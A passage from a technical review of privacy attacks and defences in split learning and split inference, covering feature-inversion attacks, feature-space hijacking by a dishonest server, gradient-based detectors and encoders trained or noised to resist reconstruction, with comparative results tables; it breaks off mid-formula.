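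Later attacks have overtaken GLASS. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, also let the search change the values that pass between the generator's internal layers. Their attack, PFO (progressive feature optimisation), works from coarse layers to fine ones and limits how far the values may move. This lets it produce images that the generator would not normally make, while the limit keeps them realistic. They compared it with older attacks on the same kind of faces and network:

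| Attack | Access to the encoder | PSNR, first cut | PSNR, second cut | PSNR, third cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 search | full | 24.1 dB | 21.3 dB | 14.1 dB |
| 2021 search | full | 28.9 dB | 24.0 dB | 19.1 dB |
| Decoder trained on pairs | queries | 25.1 dB | 23.0 dB | 20.8 dB |
| GLASS | full | 29.3 dB | 25.5 dB | 20.3 dB |
| PFO | full | 33.1 dB | 27.4 dB | 21.8 dB |
| PFO by trial and error | queries | 19.3 dB | 17.5 dB | 14.3 dB |

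Without the encoder's weights, PFO cannot calculate which way to adjust the code, so it tries variations and keeps the better ones. Its reconstructions are then almost 14 dB worse at the first cut than they are with the weights, and worse than an ordinary decoder's at all three cuts. A server that can only query the encoder would do better to train a decoder. At the third cut, PFO beats a decoder by only 1 dB even when the server knows the encoder's weights.

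StyleGAN works best when the generator suits the data, such as a face generator for faces. Lei and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, their attack, DRAG, estimates the finished image, passes the estimate through the encoder, and compares the resulting features with the client's. It then nudges the unfinished image to reduce the mismatch. DRAG repeats each step several times because one nudge is seldom enough.

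Generators can also improve decoders. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, presented FIA-Flow, which needs only image–feature pairs from queries and inverts an image in one step. It works with the codes that an autoencoder uses to store images in compressed form:

1. One network converts the features into a rough code, s. Ren and colleagues train it to bring s close to the true image's code, c, and the decoded picture close to the original.
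2. Another network, adapted from Stable Diffusion 2.1, learns how to move from s to c. It sees points along the straight line between them and minimises the squared error in predicting the difference, c − s. A further penalty compares the resulting picture with the original.
3. To attack a new image, FIA-Flow adds the predicted difference to s and decodes the result.

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, improved on FIA-Flow with a decoder that starts from a random draw around the predicted code, learns how widely to spread the draws, and uses the features at every later step. They retrained FIA-Flow and other recent attacks under the same conditions and tested them on five current networks, using ImageNet images of 512 by 512 pixels. The new decoder's LPIPS ranged from 0.154 to 0.197, against 0.163 to 0.207 for FIA-Flow at its best setting of five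 steps. The improvement is modest but appears on all five networks. FIA-Flow remains far better when the attacker can run only one step, unless the newer decoder gets extra training.

Which attack is strongest against a known encoder is less clear. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared their attacks with DRAG.

### Depth and feature size

Features from deeper layers are harder to invert in every one of these studies. In ResNet-50 and similar networks they also contain fewer numbers, so depth and size change together. Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others:

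| Stage where the client stops | Features per number in the image | PSNR | Label match | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.3 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Second | 2.7 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Third | 1.3 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Fourth | 0.67 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

For the last column, a vision-language model described the original and the reconstruction, then judged whether the descriptions referred to the same main object. The sharp drop comes at the fourth stage, the only one with fewer features than the image has pixel values. That stage is also the closest to the classifier's decision, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer features from the effect of being closer to the decision.

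CLIP's transformer version can separate them. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers, giving 150,528 in total, as many as the image itself contains. This total stays the same through all 12 layers. Lei and colleagues attacked the model at five depths, using ten images from each of three collections. In each cell below, the first figure is MS-SSIM, which measures structural similarity at several scales (higher means closer), and the second is LPIPS (lower means closer).

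| Layer where the client stops | 2021 search | Decoder trained on pairs | DRAG | DRAG with a bedroom generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.82 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.36 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.49 |

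Reconstruction gets worse with depth even though the number of features stays the same. Later layers keep the information used for the network's task and give similar features to images that differ in other ways. The table also shows that a generator helps little at shallow layers, where the features determine the image almost completely. The 2021 search, which uses no generator, matched or outperformed DRAG up to layer 3.

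The amount of information in the features also affects reconstruction quality at a fixed depth. Perera and colleagues encoded the features of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, as a heavily compressed JPEG image. The network's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The reconstructions got worse, with PSNR falling from 20.8 to 16.8 dB and LPIPS rising from 0.171 to 0.353, even though the attackers had trained on compressed features. The layer was the same throughout, so the compression must have caused the drop in quality.

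### Pairs, mismatched data and the encoder's design

Estimating an unknown linear encoder for 784-pixel images takes at least 784 independent pairs. FIA-Flow worked with far fewer on much larger images. At ResNet-50's fourth stage, reducing the number of pairs from 4,096 to 128 lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.0 dB and label match from 36.8 to 27.7 per cent. Stable Diffusion already supplies most of the information about photographs that the attack needs, so the attack only has to learn from the pairs how features correspond to images. Each pair probably also provides many training examples, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position.

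This is a low number of pairs, but the reconstructions were poor even with many more. The vision-language model recognised the same main object in 18.0 per cent of them with 4,096 pairs and in 12.5 per cent with 128. Ren and colleagues do not report how few pairs would suffice at a shallow layer, where an attack can recover much more. Perera and colleagues used 68,410 pairs, so their better results do not show what a server with only a few hundred could achieve.

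The resemblance between the attacker's images and the private ones matters more at deeper cuts. Qiu and colleagues replaced PFO's generator, trained on other people's photographs from CelebA, with one trained on FFHQ, a different face dataset. PSNR fell by 1.2 dB at the first cut, 2.5 dB at the second and 2.9 dB at the third. GLASS lost slightly more at the first cut and slightly less at the others.

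DRAG shows the same pattern under a much bigger mismatch. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms, the reconstructions from layers 0 and 3 were barely worse. LPIPS at layer 0 improved, perhaps because Stable Diffusion's own compression blurs fine detail. At layer 12, LPIPS worsened from 0.19 to 0.49. The two models differ in more than their training pictures, but it makes sense that a poor generator does the most harm at the layer where reconstruction depends on it most.

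An attacker can adapt the generator to the target, but this helped little in the one test of it. Li and colleagues used GLASS++, a version of their attack in which a trained network chooses the starting code. Replacing the CelebA generator with the FFHQ one lowered PSNR from 26.6 to 24.0 dB, and adjusting the generator's weights to fit the client's features recovered only about 0.3 dB of that loss.

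A substitute encoder depends on the public images in a different way, since the server also uses them to imitate the client. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* varied them at the second cut layer:

- Public images from CIFAR-10 itself gave 22.8 dB, and images of the same ten classes from another collection gave 22.2.
- For faces, the same change of collection lowered PSNR from 21.6 to 17.1 dB, probably because the two collections frame and align faces differently.
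- With no animals among the public images, the PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 20.4 dB. With only animals, it was 18.4.
- Cutting the public images for CIFAR-10 from 5,000 to 1,000 reduced quality only slightly.

The missing classes mattered far less here than in Suetake and colleagues' attack on UMAP. A neural network applies the same early layers to images of dogs and lorries, so what the server learns from one class helps it reconstruct the other.

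Hiding the network's design gives little protection. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* built substitutes from three different types of network, without using any information about the client's design, and the reconstructions were about equally good. FIA-Flow does not need the design either. The encoder's weights are more useful to an attacker, since PFO performs worse without them.

The type of network can affect how well a particular attack works. Qiu and colleagues found a convolutional version of CLIP the hardest to invert, with a PSNR of 16.0 dB at the first cut, and suggested that its training task might be the reason. But Lei and colleagues reached an MS-SSIM of 0.93 after the first block of the same network, and 0.98 with the 2021 search. PFO seems poorly suited to this network, so its low score is weak evidence that the features are safe.

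### Recovered and invented detail

A generator produces sharp images whether or not their details are correct. Perera and colleagues tested an earlier diffusion decoder, FeatInv, which scored best on all five networks on an automated measure of image quality that does not use the original image. However, its LPIPS distance was about twice that of their own method, and on ConvNeXt its PSNR was more than 5 dB lower. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 2021 search scored best on a similar quality measure even though its images were almost pure noise.

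Sharpening a reconstruction can still reveal what kind of object the original image showed. At ResNet-50's fourth stage, the first half of FIA-Flow alone produced blurred images, and a classifier labelled only 4.4 per cent of them correctly. Adding the generator raised this to 36.8 per cent, while PSNR stayed at about 20.3 dB. The features evidently contained information about the kind of object that the blurred images did not show clearly enough for the classifier. The generator used this information to produce a recognisable dog or lighthouse, though details such as the dog's markings may not match any dog the client photographed.

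A reconstruction can get the right label without showing the right object. A feature-matching search at the same stage had a label match of 27.3 per cent, but its PSNR was only 13.6 dB and the vision-language model found the right main object in 9.4 per cent of its images. The classifier that assigned the labels was a ResNet-50, like the client's network. If the two had the same weights, any image that closely matched the original's fourth-stage features would get the same label as the original, whatever it looked like.

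Perera and colleagues state that a realistic image must contain detail that the features do not determine, so the decoder has to generate it. On ConvNeXt, a single step of their method returns roughly the average of the images that fit the features, with a PSNR of 21.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.42. After 20 evaluations of the network, PSNR was 20.8 dB and LPIPS 0.17. The final image looks much more like a photograph, but its pixels are slightly less accurate on average because wrongly guessed detail adds more pixel error than a blur does.

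The same trade-off explains why the scores in the CLIP table disagree. The plain decoder has a higher MS-SSIM than DRAG at every layer, but DRAG has a much lower LPIPS from layer 6 onwards. This is because the decoder leaves uncertain fine detail vague, while DRAG fills in a specific version. Neither kind of score tracks human judgements of privacy well, so the table does not show which attack exposes more about a person.

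An attacker can tell recovered details from invented ones by producing several reconstructions from the same features. Suppose the features reveal that a car has a number plate but not what is on it. One reconstruction might show a legible number, but ten would show ten different numbers, while the car's colour and position stayed the same. FIA-Flow returns one image for each set of features, so it doesn't allow this check. The method of Perera and colleagues starts each reconstruction from a different random draw, and they took five samples per image in their tests.

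Their decoder also predicts a map of how uncertain each part of the image's code is. They use the map to set the starting noise, but it could also show an attacker which areas to distrust. The map reflects that neighbouring values often vary together. For instance, if the exact course of an edge is uncertain, all the values along it shift at once.

Passing the reconstruction back through the encoder gives a weaker check. If its features differ from the client's, the picture must be wrong somewhere, but a wrong picture can also produce matching features, just as (2, 2, 2) had the same representation as the true record (2, 3, 1) under the linear encoder. On Swin, another of the five networks, FIA-Flow's one-step images matched the client's features slightly better than Perera and colleagues' images did, but had a worse LPIPS (0.181 against 0.159).

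Changing the generator is a more informative test of how much the features reveal. If a reconstructed face looks the same whether the generator was trained on faces or bedrooms, most of its detail must come from the features. By this test, features from CLIP's first three layers reveal nearly the whole image, while much of the detail in reconstructions from its last layer comes from the generator.

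How reliable agreement between samples is depends on the images the generator learned from. If none of its training X-rays showed a rare tumour, every sample might omit it, and the server would wrongly conclude that the patient was healthy. A server that can query the encoder can look for such errors by encoding images it already has, reconstructing them, and checking which details are correct. A server that relies on a substitute encoder has no images paired with features from the real encoder to test against.

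A reconstruction can serve many purposes even if some details are wrong. Perera and colleagues ran CLIP on the original images and on their reconstructions, and the two classifications agreed for 79 to 81 per cent of images across the five networks. So a client that sends features for detecting one kind of object also lets the server look for many others.

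## A server that steers the client's network during training

A dishonest server in split learning can train the client's encoder to produce features that are easy to decode, because the client updates its layers using whatever gradient the server sends. The client cannot see the server's layers, so it cannot directly check which error that gradient would reduce.

Suppose the client's encoder multiplies a positive number x by a weight w, giving z = wx. If the server returns a gradient g for z, the client changes w by −ηgx, where η is a small step size. For the same x, a negative g then makes z larger and a positive g makes it smaller, whether or not the change helps with the task the client agreed to train on.

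### Pulling features into a known space

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes an attack called feature-space hijacking, in which the server steers the client's network during training. The server needs public data of the same general kind as the client's, such as other images of faces if the client's data are faces. It does not need labels, and it does not need to know the design of the client's network or even the task.

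The server trains its own encoder and decoder on the public data, so that the decoder can recover any image from its features. It also trains a discriminator C to give high values to features from its own encoder and low values to the client's. It then sends the client the gradient of

log(1 − C(f(x)))

where f is the client's encoder. This error falls when the discriminator mistakes the client's features for the server's. As the client reduces it, its features move into the space that the server's decoder already covers. An attack with a substitute encoder sets up a similar contest, but there the server adjusts its own encoder to match the client's.

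Suppose the private and public records are all numbers between 0 and 10, and the server's encoder doubles them, so its features run from 0 to 20. The client's network multiplies each record by w. If w starts at 0.5, the client's features run from 0 to 5, and the server pushes them up until they also reach 20. By then w is 2, and the server can recover each private record by halving the feature it receives.

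As with a substitute encoder, the server can end up with a wrong match. If the client's encoder could also add a constant, it might learn 20 − 2x, which covers the same range. The server would then decode a 3 as a 7. The discriminator could detect this only if the records were unevenly spread, for instance with more low values than high ones. Images vary much less symmetrically, which probably helps to explain why the attack usually matches them correctly.

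Keeping the labels and final layers at the client, as in the U-shaped form, does not prevent the attack, because the server can send made-up inputs to those layers and ignore the gradient that comes back.

### How well hijacking works

Pasquini and colleagues used each dataset's training images as the client's private data and its validation images as the server's public data. The server needed about 1,000 training steps to reconstruct images accurately on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and 3,000 on CelebA faces. Across the four cut layers tested, a deeper cut slowed the attack but made almost no difference to the final error. Deeper features were consistently harder to invert for a server that follows the protocol, but a hijacking server can train the extra layers to keep the details needed for reconstruction.

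In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) measured the SSIM between originals and reconstructions when the attack was not stopped. It averaged 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but sorted into 100 classes. Each average covers only ten images, and the attack does not use the classes, so the gap between the two CIFAR collections may not be meaningful.

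The attack can work even when the public data differs considerably from the private data. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA, which consists mostly of white adults, using public images from UTKFace, which covers more ethnic groups and ages from 0 to 116. The error was almost the same as with public images from CelebA itself. With the datasets swapped, the server reconstructed infants and greyscale photographs, although CelebA contains neither. When they removed one digit at a time from the public MNIST images, the server reconstructed the missing digit only slightly worse than the others, except for 0, which was noticeably harder.

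In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) removed the images of bags from the public Fashion-MNIST data. The server then reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes.

The server can also try to infer a single attribute. If it replaces the decoder with a simple classifier and trains its encoder to separate men from women, the client's features become easy to separate by sex too. Pasquini and colleagues inferred the sex of people in private photographs with over 90 per cent accuracy, in fewer steps than full reconstruction took. This version requires public images labelled with the attribute.

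### Noise in the client's updates

Gawron and Stubbings tested whether differential privacy stops the attack. In their design, the client limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it before updating its layers. This is the usual way to train a network with differential privacy, and it leaves the client in control of the noise. They ran the attack on MNIST:

| Privacy level | Training steps | Result |
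|---|---|---|
| ε = 100 | 10,000 | much lower error than with ε = 10 |
| ε = 10 | 10,000 | poor reconstructions, with the error still falling |
| ε = 10 | 100,000 | very low error |
| ε = 0.5 | 100,000 | much higher error than with ε = 10, but still falling |

They claim in their abstract that the attack achieves low error at any ε, but the last test does not show this. They expected more steps to lower the error in that test too. They also don't say whether they increased the noise for the longer runs. Noise that gives ε = 10 over 10,000 steps gives a weaker guarantee over 100,000, so the stated ε may overstate the protection there.

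Their conclusion that differential privacy can "at most delay" the attack still seems reasonable. The noise must still let the client learn an honest task, and a client that can learn one task can generally learn another. The server also has some control over how long training lasts, because clients rely on it to report the model's performance. Fu, Ma and colleagues repeated the test in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023) and also found the noise ineffective.

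None of this contradicts the differential privacy guarantee, which limits how much any one training record can change the weights of the client's network. The guarantee doesn't cover the features, which the client sends separately and without noise. Suppose a client trains with very strict differential privacy and ends up with the weight w = 2. No single patient had much influence on that weight, but if the client sends the feature 74, a server that knows the weight can divide 74 by 2 to recover the record, 37.

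Shabbir and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that differential privacy protects individual contributions but does not prevent full reconstruction. That is true when the noise is added to the updates. Adding enough noise to the features themselves would limit reconstruction, but it would reduce accuracy much more.

Penalising the client's network for revealing its input has a different weakness, which is that the server can outweigh the penalty. Pasquini and colleagues tested a client that tries to reduce the statistical dependence between its images and its features while learning the task. A very heavy penalty stopped the attack on MNIST, but would also have stopped the network from learning anything useful. When the server multiplied its own error by 25, the penalty became small by comparison and the attack worked again.

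### Reducing the input or the features

Gawron and Stubbings had some success with compressing images before they entered the client's network, because a server that steers the encoder cannot recover detail the encoder never receives. They used PCA to reduce CelebA faces to either four or two principal components and ran the attack for up to 100,000 steps. The people in the reconstructions were no longer identifiable, although some distinctive features might have remained.

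The intended task was to predict whether the person was male or female, but Gawron and Stubbings do not report how accurately a model could do this from such compressed images. Accuracy would presumably fall more on a task that depended on fine detail. Gawron and Stubbings warn that the server might still infer sensitive attributes.

Reducing the number of features after the client's network is less likely to work against hijacking. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cut-layer output by a fixed random matrix, which can shrink it from 4,096 numbers to 128. Its reconstruction tests assume a server that follows the protocol. During training, the client's layers adapt to the matrix by learning to put useful information into the 128 numbers. A hijacking server could exploit the same adaptation to make those numbers describe the image. They would hold less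 detail than the full output, but 128 well-chosen numbers can describe a small image fairly well.

### Checking whether the labels matter

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that clients could detect the attack, because clients never have the whole network and the server can train a separate, honest model to pass any test of accuracy. Training a simple classifier on the client's own features isn't a reliable way to detect it either. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, found that such a classifier reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST after honest training and 91.5 per cent after the server had trained the network on random labels. A hijacked encoder should keep even more information about the image, since the server has to reconstruct the image from the encoder's output.

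SplitGuard instead detects a hijacking server by checking whether its gradients depend on the labels, as an honest server's would. The client occasionally gives a batch random labels and compares the gradients it gets back with those from normal batches. If the server is honest, the gradients from the mislabelled batches should be larger and point in a different direction. If the two sets of gradients are similar, the client stops training.

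When the client mislabelled a tenth of its batches, SplitGuard caught every hijacking run on four image datasets. A fast decision rule caught the attack while the reconstructions were still little more than noise, but it raised false alarms in 90 per cent of honest runs on CIFAR-100. A majority vote over many scores reduced the false-alarm rate to 11 per cent, but the client needed about 65 per cent of the first pass through the data to reach a decision. The client discards the gradients from mislabelled batches, but an honest server unknowingly trains on those batches. Erdoğan and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy from this after three passes.

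They also suggest combining SplitGuard with differential privacy. Noise that only delays the attack could still give the client time to notice it.

### Evasion and passive checks

Fu and colleagues showed that a server can learn to recognise the mislabelled records used in the check and respond to them as an honest server would, while it continues to hijack the rest of the training. SplitGuard could not distinguish this server from an honest one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CelebA. The evasion hardly reduced the quality of the reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, their SSIM was about 0.66 to 0.67, similar to that of an ordinary, uninterrupted hijacking attack.

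Fu and colleagues proposed Gradients Scrutinizer, a check that does not alter the training data. The client sorts the gradients it receives by the true labels of the records. In honest training, two pictures of cats tend to produce more similar gradients than a picture of a cat and one of a lorry. In a hijacked run, this difference should be much smaller. The method combines the size of the difference, the overlap between the similarities of same-label and different-label pairs, and the stability of the similarities over time. It detected hijacking at the 59th training step on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, before the server could reconstruct anything meaningful.

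The paper also offers a proof that the expected difference is exactly zero in a hijacked run, because the server's error contains no label. The proof overlooks that a gradient can depend on the picture even if it does not depend on the label. Cats and lorries look different, so the two groups may still differ a little. The experiments are better evidence for the method. It detected the server that had evaded SplitGuard, and four other attempts to make hijacking gradients depend on labels. Small batches and uneven classes made the signal noisier but did not prevent detection.

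SplitOut detects hijacking without comparing labels. Before joining, the client trains a complete copy of the network on about 1 per cent of its data and saves the resulting gradients as examples of honest ones. During real training, it compares how closely these examples surround each new gradient with how closely they surround one another. Gradients from hijacking are more scattered, so the method flags them as outliers. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

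The table compares SplitOut with two of SplitGuard's decision rules. Each entry gives the share of honest runs that raised a false alarm, then how far into the first pass, on average, the client detected an attack. All three methods detected every run of the original hijacking attack.

| Data | SplitGuard, fast rule | SplitGuard, majority vote | SplitOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1%, 1.6% | 0%, 55% | 0%, 1.1% |
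| Fashion-MNIST | 9%, 1.6% | 0%, 55% | 0%, 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, 11% | 2%, 70% | 2%, 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90%, 12% | 11%, 65% | 14%, 1.3% |

SplitOut also caught every run of the attack that evades SplitGuard, and at least 98 per cent of runs in which the server mixed honest and hijacking gradients. Its false alarms on the CIFAR datasets fell to zero when the client used more data for the initial training, but this requires more computation, which many clients join split learning to avoid. The client also needs to know the design of the whole network, or something close to it. With a smaller copy of the network, SplitOut still detected every attack, but even when the initial training used 75 per cent of the client's data, it raised false alarms in 4 per cent of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on CIFAR-100.

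If few servers are dishonest, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one server in 100 hijacks training and the method wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, about two alarms in three will be false. A hospital with sensitive records might accept that, but it would need a way to investigate alarms so that it doesn't abandon a legitimate project.

### Where detection stands

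Published detection methods can detect the published hijacking attacks, but they have been tested on closely related attacks, all of which pull the client's features towards those of a network that the server controls. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that SplitOut may do worse against a different kind of hijacking, or one that begins after a period of honest training. Honest gradients change as a network learns, so examples from the first pass may not resemble later ones. Erdoğan and colleagues say that the earlier detectors have the same difficulty with late attacks.

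Attacks and defences seem to have advanced little since then. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still illustrates them with SplitGuard, the attack that evades it, and SplitOut. Shabbir and colleagues (2025) concluded that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training, and *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) also reports gaps in the existing defences.

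Gawron and Stubbings recommend secure computing environments that run only certified training code, which would prevent the server from substituting another task. Clients would then depend on the certification and the security of the hardware. Such an environment would not protect the features if the server could still copy them out of it. A detector that examines gradients would not protect them either. A server can train the agreed model honestly, send correct gradients throughout, and use a substitute encoder to reconstruct the client's records from saved features.

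## Encoders trained, noised or divided to resist inversion

A client cannot stop the server from saving its features, but it can try to make them reveal less about the input by training its layers to hide the input, adding noise, or dividing the features among servers that do not share what they receive. Most of these defences reduce accuracy somewhat, and many proved weaker against better decoders than they first appeared. The tests below all assume a server that follows the protocol, because a hijacking server can send gradients that outweigh a privacy penalty.

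### Penalising dependence on the input

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, add a privacy penalty to the usual training error. The network minimises

α₁ · DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ · CCE(Y_true, Y)

where X is a batch of inputs, Z is their features at the cut layer, CCE is the ordinary classification error, and the two weights set the balance between privacy and accuracy. DCOR is the distance correlation, which measures whether inputs that are far apart also have features that are far apart. To compute it, the client makes a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs and another for their features, then centres each table so that its rows and columns average zero. If A_ij and B_ij are the centred entries,

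DCOR = √( Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij²) )

A rotation preserves every distance, so the distance correlation between the inputs and their rotated copies is 1. A population value of zero would mean the features were independent of the input and therefore useless for the task. The client trains its layers alone for a while before it sends anything, because the first features it sent would otherwise leak the most.

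The test attacker trained a decoder on leaked pairs of images and features, using 9,000 pairs for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Vepakomma and colleagues report that the penalty reduced distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22, with a relatively small loss of accuracy. On a collection of faces, the classifier still reached 82 per cent accuracy, and the reconstructions looked more like the average face. Uniform noise that prevented reconstruction reduced accuracy to chance. Vepakomma and colleagues acknowledge that a better decoder might exist.

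Low distance correlation does not prove that features are hard to invert. Suppose the records are ages from 0 to 99, and the encoder replaces each age with a code from a fixed, randomly shuffled list of the same numbers. Neighbouring ages no longer have neighbouring codes, so the distance correlation is about as low as for unrelated numbers. But an attacker who knows enough pairs of ages and codes can look up the age for each code. Neural encoders are smoother than this, but they can still reduce the penalty by scrambling information as well as by discarding it.

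### Training against a simulated attacker

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022), in *ResSFL*, penalise what a decoder can actually recover. During training, the client runs a decoder D of its own alongside its encoder C and the server's layers S:

min over C and S, max over D: CCE(S(C(x)), y) + λ · SSIM(D(C(x)), x)

The decoder is trained to make its reconstruction as similar as possible to the input, and the encoder is trained to prevent this while keeping the features useful for classification. The constant λ sets the weight of privacy in the encoder's objective.

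The simulated decoder has to be strong, since an encoder trained against a weak decoder gained little resistance to better ones. But the strongest decoder that Li and colleagues used needs over three times as much computation as the client's own layers. The encoder also leaks early in training, before it has learned to resist inversion. Li and colleagues therefore have a party with more computing power first train a resistant encoder on another dataset. Clients start from this encoder and adjust it slowly, using a decoder that needs little computation and that they update only every fifth step. A narrow layer at the cut also reduces the number of features.

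The attacking server had full access to the encoder and to images from the same collection, and used whichever of four decoders worked best. When Li and colleagues transferred an encoder from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the decoder's squared error per pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.050, while accuracy fell from 68.5 to 67.5 per cent. Guessing the collection's average colour for every pixel would give an error of about 0.07, so the decoder recovered fairly little. With 100 clients, the error was 0.046 and accuracy was 65.8 per cent.

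Resistance to inversion does not always transfer from one dataset to another. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error was only 0.005. From CIFAR-10 to a collection of faces, it reached 0.021, but accuracy fell from 82.2 to 65.2 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that resistance carries over from a dataset where it is hard to achieve to one where it is easier, but not the other way. A hospital that adopts someone else's resistant encoder would have to attack it with the hospital's own images to find out whether it still resists inversion.

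### Noise on the features or the input

In the simplest defence, which needs no retraining, the client adds random noise to its features, often from a Laplace distribution, or sets a random share of them to zero (dropout). Both methods alter features regardless of whether the task or the attacker relies on them. In *Adversarial Representation Sharing*, Chen, Qiang and Ruan (2022) instead choose noise that disrupts the attacker's decoder. Suppose the decoder estimates a pixel by adding up 100 features. Adding 1 or −1 to each at random moves the estimate by only about 10, because the changes mostly cancel, whereas adding 1 to all of them moves it by 100.

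In their scheme, participants share a common encoder, and each trains a substitute decoder, D, on its own data. Starting from the clean representation z, a participant repeats this step n times:

z ← z + (ε/n) · sign( m · ∇_z ‖x − D(z)‖ )

The gradient gives the direction to move each feature to make the reconstruction worse. The constant ε limits the total change to each feature and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The mask m is a secret list of zeros and ones that determines which features the participant changes. If there were no secret mask, an attacker could add the same kind of noise to its own features and train a decoder to undo it.

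The attackers in the tests were other participants who had trained on noisy features, but with their own masks. At ε = 50, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 92.8 per cent on MNIST digits and from 93.7 to 88.3 per cent on a face task. The PSNR of reconstructed faces fell from 22.6 to 8.8 dB in one test. In another, it was 9.9 dB, compared with 15.5 dB under random noise of the same size.

Much of this protection depends on the attacker not knowing the mask. On MNIST, the reconstruction error was 0.119 when the attacker's mask differed from the victim's in every position, 0.082 when half the positions matched, as they would for two random masks, and 0.021 when all of them matched. Chen and colleagues calculate that a random guess at a 256-position mask has almost no chance of matching even three-quarters of it. However, an attacker who has one of the victim's records and its shared representation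 can work out nearly the whole mask. Because the step leaves the masked features unchanged, the attacker can encode the record with the common encoder and compare the two representations to see which features the victim changed. The attacker can then use the unchanged features, about half of the total, free of noise.

A February 2026 scheme for federated split learning, in which many clients train copies of the same split network, puts the noise on the images before they enter the network. Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026), in *Guarding the Middle*, also average the cut-layer features of at least three clients before the training server processes them. Their attacker is that server, which knows the design of the client's layers and trains a decoder on similar images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

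| Defence | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.949 |
| Noise on the images | 0.010 | 0.922 |
| Averaging over clients | 0.035 | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.547 |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The results on other data were less clear. On handwritten letters, for instance, the squared error was slightly lower with the defence than without it. With two other networks, the attack mostly failed even on undefended features (SSIM was 0.118 and 0.065 on CIFAR-10), so those tests are weak evidence about the defence. Moving the cut one block deeper lowered SSIM from 0.547 to 0.035, a larger effect than the defence had, but the client had to do more computation.

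Zaland and colleagues describe the noise as differential privacy, but it is far too weak to give a useful guarantee. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can be as much as 55 apart in Euclidean distance, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel gives an ε of many thousands. The averaging also needs a separate server that receives each client's features before they are averaged. If that server's operator tries to reconstruct the records, or colludes with the training server, averaging gives no protection.

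### Dividing the features among servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes PrivDFS, in which the client sends each of several servers only part of the features. The client runs a single layer, then blurs the features, mixes and shuffles their channels, adds noise, and cuts the result into patches that it scatters across three shares. Each server processes its share separately, and the client combines the partial results into a prediction. The scheme assumes that the servers do not pool their shares.

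The attacker is one server that can query the client's encoder and trains a diffusion model to reconstruct images from its share. With training images from a similar but different collection, it did much worse than against ordinary split inference:

| Data | Scheme | Accuracy | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary split inference | 96.8% | 23.0 dB | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10 | PrivDFS | 92.5% | 13.8 dB | 0.432 |
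| CelebA | Ordinary split inference | 91.3% | 19.7 dB | 0.840 |
| CelebA | PrivDFS | 90.8% | 8.9 dB | 0.129 |

An attacker with three of six shares did hardly any better on either dataset. The client needed about a seventieth of the computation that a deeper cut would take to give similar privacy on CIFAR-10.

Dividing the channels among servers gives little protection by itself. When Liu and colleagues only shuffled the channels and gave each server a third of them, reconstructions on CIFAR-10 had an SSIM of 0.888. Most of the protection comes from cutting and scattering the patches. Without that step, SSIM rose to 0.909, but accuracy also recovered to 96.4 per cent, so the step also causes nearly all the accuracy loss.

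To resist an attacker with images from the client's own collection, they train the encoder against simulated diffusion attackers, one for each share. The encoder minimises the task error plus λ times

(1/N) Σ_i [ SSIM(x, x̃_i) − MSE(x, x̃_i) ]

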